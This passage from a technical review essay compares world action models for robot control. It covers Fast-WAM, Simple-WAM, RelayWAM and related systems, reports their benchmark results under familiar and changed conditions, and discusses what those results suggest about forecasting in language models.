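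The team also trained the models on 60 hours of demonstrations of a real robot folding towels. The version trained without video prediction succeeded in only 10% of trials, while the three trained with it did much better. Of those three, the video-first version succeeded most often, but Fast-WAM finished faster. The VLA π0.5, which had already been trained on a large amount of other robot data, did better than all of them.

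Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to choose its movements, while the version that generates video first took 810. The longer delay also gives the robot more to predict, because more can change around it before it acts.

Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may help mainly by improving a model's representations during training. But they tested the models under conditions much like those in the training data. Even RoboTwin's randomized scenes resembled 25,000 of the demonstrations.

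### Unfamiliar conditions

In September, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, compared Fast-WAM with the joint version again, using the same video generator, training data and amount of training for both. The two nearly tied on familiar LIBERO tasks, but not on the tests that differed more from the training:

| Test | Joint version | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|
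| Familiar tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed conditions | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Only ten demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, without any data on them | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, seen only in video | 69.9% | 5.9% |

The changed conditions come from LIBERO-Plus, which alters the camera angle, lighting, background, layout, instruction wording and the robot's starting position, and adds noise to the images.

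For the new tasks, the researchers withheld one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and trained the action network on the other three. In the last test, they also trained the video network on videos of the withheld tasks, without robot commands. The joint version's action network had learned to turn predicted video into movements, so it could use what the video network had learned about a new task. Fast-WAM's action network had no access to those predictions. The builders of WAMs hoped for this advantage when they separated predicting a video from inferring the movements that would produce it.

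The advantage was smaller for harder tasks. The joint version succeeded in about 95% of trials when the withheld tasks involved spatial relations or different objects, but in only 32% when the withheld tasks were long.

Tests on a real two-armed robot gave similar results. Under changed conditions, the joint version completed 68.3% of task steps and Fast-WAM completed 25.2%. On a new task seen only in video, the joint version completed 68.9% and Fast-WAM 10.0%. These results limit the conclusion from Fast-WAM's original scores to familiar conditions, but they don't contradict the scores themselves.

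### One pass over pure noise

The same study also tested how much of the future a model has to generate. Like DreamZero, the joint version turns random noise into future frames, running its video network once for each of ten steps. Zhou, Ni and colleagues stopped the trained model's video network after the first step, and the action network used the internal state from that step for the whole action chunk.

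The future frames are still pure noise during the first step. Yet on one group of LIBERO tasks, running the video network for only that step beat Fast-WAM by 26 points under changed conditions, by 8 points with ten demonstrations, and by 90 points on tasks seen only in video. Running it for more steps never added more than 1.8 points.

The noise contains no information about the scene, so any benefit must come from what the network computes when it processes the noise. The training objective suggests what this might be. During training, the network receives a mixture of the true future frames y and random noise ε:

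y_τ = (1 − τ)y + τε

Here τ is the share of noise, and the network learns to output ε − y. When τ is 1, its input for the future frames is only ε. The output with the smallest average squared error is then

û = ε − E[y | o, g]

where E[y | o, g] is the average of all the futures that could follow from the current image o and the instruction g. A perfectly trained network would therefore have to work out the average future in its first pass. If a cup could end up on either of two shelves, this average would be roughly a blurred picture with a faint cup on each. The later steps turn the blur into one sharp video.

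A real network only approximates this average, and the action network uses the video network's intermediate states instead of its output. Still, the derivation makes the result less strange, because it suggests that the robot benefits from a rough forecast and doesn't need a finished picture of the future. A model can hold such a forecast in its internal state without generating the video.

Zhou, Ni and colleagues then built Simple-WAM, which always uses a single pass and trains on pure noise half the time. It succeeded in 79.5% of trials under the changed conditions, compared with 67.7% for the joint version. It took 75 milliseconds per action chunk, compared with 287 for the joint version and 62 for Fast-WAM. The researchers suggest that an unfamiliar camera angle or background can corrupt a generated video but not pure noise. That seems plausible, since most of DreamZero's failures also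 came from errors in its predicted video.

### Extra computation and familiar inputs

The noisy frames might help simply because they give the network many more positions at which to compute, which it could use for anything. To test this, the researchers trained versions in which zeros or learned numbers replaced the noise. The extra positions alone were not enough. On one group of LIBERO tasks, success under changed conditions fell from 87.5% to 65.3% with zeros and 59.8% with learned numbers. On tasks seen only in video, it fell from 97% to about 10% in both cases.

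The drop may also occur because the video generator processed noisy frames throughout its pretraining but never received zeros in their place. Zhou, Ni and colleagues explain it this way. This explanation is compatible with a rough forecast, because a network may forecast well only when its input resembles its training data. But the noise could also just keep the network working normally, so that it produces better features of the present scene.

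The tasks seen only in video are evidence against that reading. The network learned from the videos how those tasks unfold, and the action network could do them only when it had access to the states computed for future frames. But these states might contain little more than which object to move and where to put it. In that case, they would represent the goal but not predict how the scene will change along the way.

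Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, tested whether a robot's actions depended on a forecast by altering the predicted frames while the robot was acting. They first compared two pairs of models. In each pair, only one model's action network could use the generated future. This access raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 16.1 and 14.9 points but lowered it on a benchmark of familiar tasks by 2.3 and 4.0 points.

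Tang and colleagues then altered the predicted frames in two ways. Mixing in up to 50% noise changed the movements by less than 1% and had no substantial effect on success. Swapping the order of two future frames lowered success by 6–11 points on familiar tasks and 24–32 points under changed conditions. They conclude that the models rely mainly on the order of events in the predicted future and much less on its exact content.

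The swap is good evidence that these models use their predictions while acting, but it is less clear that they use the order of the frames. Such models are normally trained on noisy frames but not on frames in the wrong order, which may be why they tolerated the noise. A fairer test of content would replace the predicted frames with equally clean ones that show a different outcome, such as the cup going to the other shelf.

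### Whether the model needs future frames at all

Like *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, the earlier *Faster-WAM* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) found that Fast-WAM does badly in unfamiliar conditions. On LIBERO-Plus, Fast-WAM succeeded 49.1% of the time and a joint version 66.3%. The paper's own model, which also makes a single pass over noise, reached 73.6%. The same design trained without future frames reached only 51.0%, so the rest of the design accounts for little of the gain over Fast-WAM. Training with future frames helped most when the camera moved, raising success from 16% to 54%.

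On a real strawberry-picking robot, Fast-WAM succeeded in 96.7% of trials under normal conditions but 45.6% with new backgrounds, lighting or distracting objects. Faster-WAM succeeded in 71.1% of those harder trials. Zhao and colleagues conclude that, to cope with such changes, a WAM needs information about the future while it acts.

But a November study, *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found another way to get most of this benefit. The researchers examined why Fast-WAM gained so little from its training. Probes showed that learning to predict video had added information about the future to the deeper layers of its video network, even though the network received only the current image. The researchers erased this information from the features available to the action network. They erased only what they couldn't predict from the robot's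 own state and movement, because a probe may simply detect the planned movement. The erasure changed the robot's movements less than drawing new random noise did.

Fast-WAM therefore carries information about the future but hardly uses it. To change this, the researchers added a small set of layers, with 35 million parameters, that extract information from the video network and pass it to the action network. The resulting model, RelayWAM, uses no future frames while it acts. The team tested video prediction and the added layers separately and together on LIBERO-Plus:

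| | No video prediction in training | Video prediction in training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the added layers | 46.3% | 51.5% |
| With the added layers | 56.4% | 72.0% |

Training with video prediction improved results by 5 points without the extra layers and by nearly 16 with them. Erasing the information about the future also changed RelayWAM's movements much more than Fast-WAM's. In apple-picking tests with a real arm under coloured lights, RelayWAM succeeded in 70% of 20 trials and Fast-WAM in 15%.

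This weakens the claim that a WAM has to process future frames while it acts. Fast-WAM's low score may be due to a poor connection between its two networks. RelayWAM still supports the idea that an internal forecast helps, because it did best when it had learned to predict video and its action network could use the result. The main experiments didn't include new tasks seen only in video, the tasks on which future frames had made the largest difference.

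On another altered version of LIBERO, RelayWAM succeeded in only 1.4% of trials when objects were in new positions, so its better use of predictive features did not give it a general ability to locate objects.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Without Seeing*, likewise found that access to a forecast isn't enough. Their model, ForeWAM, uses a smaller video generator, and running it for a single pass over noise raised success on LIBERO-Plus only from 53.6% to 58.5%. They also trained some of the network's internal states to match another network's compact description of how the scene changed between a current and a future image. This training alone gave 54.8%, but combining it with the generator's pass gave 76.7%. A video contains many changes that don't matter to the robot, and the extra training probably made the forecast emphasize those that do.

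Some policies do well in changed conditions without any such forecast. Zhou, Ni and colleagues report 84.4% on LIBERO-Plus for π0.5, higher than any of the WAMs above. In ForeWAM's tests on a real robot with altered objects, π0.5 succeeded in 45% of trials, its predecessor π0 in 60%, ForeWAM in 40% and Fast-WAM in 10%. Both VLAs had trained on far more robot data. Varied experience can apparently make up for a lack of prediction, as Kirsh's idea of pre-tuning suggests. However, π0.5 could not learn from videos that lacked robot commands, and it succeeded in only 9.4% of trials on LIBERO's withheld tasks. Simple-WAM, which could learn from those videos, reached 73.6%.

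### When a prediction helps during a task

A robot may need a forecast at some moments and not at others. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 trials of five long tasks on a real robot to find out when. They compared a joint WAM with a version whose action network could not access the predicted future. A larger share of that version's failures happened while the robot was still searching for an object or approaching it, whereas more of the joint WAM's remaining failures happened during contact.

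These figures are shares of the failures, so they don't show that prediction was useless during contact. In a second test, the researchers disturbed different parts of the predicted future. The robot depended more on frames further ahead while approaching an object, and more on the nearest frames while grasping and placing it. Their model, ProWAM, therefore estimates how far the task has progressed and adjusts its use of the predicted frames.

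This counts slightly against the view that robots need prediction mainly to handle contact. The predictions seem to have helped most with choosing where to go, perhaps because video contains little information about force.

A model that relies on generated video can also fail almost completely when the video is wrong. *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) disabled 48 of the 720 attention heads, which pass information between positions, in one world-action model's video network. These 48 heads tracked movement from frame to frame. Success fell from 57.9% to 0.9%, a much larger drop than when 48 random heads were disabled, and the motion in the predicted videos broke down too. This is strong evidence that the model depends on its representation of motion, but another robot could do the same tasks without generating video.

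Other vehicles on a road keep moving by themselves, unlike the objects in most of these tabletop tasks. *The DAWN of World-Action Interactive Models* (2026) describes a driving model that predicts how the scene will develop, uses the prediction to revise its planned action, then updates the prediction to fit the new plan. The full model's driving score was 87.9. The score fell to 81.6 when the planner couldn't use the predictions, and to 84.9 when the predictions no longer depended on the planned action.

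The second result is especially relevant because the other models in this section, like DreamZero, mostly don't predict the effects of a particular plan. DAWN's results suggest that predicting those effects helps further, at least in traffic. DAWN didn't need to simulate the future in full, but it did clearly worse without any explicit prediction.

### What this means for language models

These results come from small video generators fine-tuned on robot demonstrations. Zhou, Ni and colleagues leave open whether their own results would hold for larger models or after more training on robot data. The exact numbers are therefore weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which beat two WAMs on RoboLab without generating any video.

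There is some evidence that prediction can also help models that aren't video generators. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports that removing predictive world modelling from a VLA lowered its success by 1.35 points on one test and 7.21 points on another. But the full model both learned to predict the future during training and used its predictions to choose actions, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

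The findings about Fast-WAM suggest two cautions for tests of language models. A model may have an internal forecast without ever describing the future, and it may not use that forecast. Familiar tasks are also poor tests of whether forecasting makes a difference, because a robot can do them well with or without a forecast.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on Astra by having it write, before each movement, what it expects the next image to show. To control for the extra computation, another version would write an equally long description of the current image. Both versions would attempt tasks in which the current image is a poor guide, such as Ember-0's task with the ball and the tray. If the predictions improved first attempts more than the descriptions did, that would be evidence that explicit predictions help Astra choose its actions. If they didn't, Astra might still be making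 predictions in its activations or hidden reasoning, and researchers can't delete those as they can a WAM's future frames.
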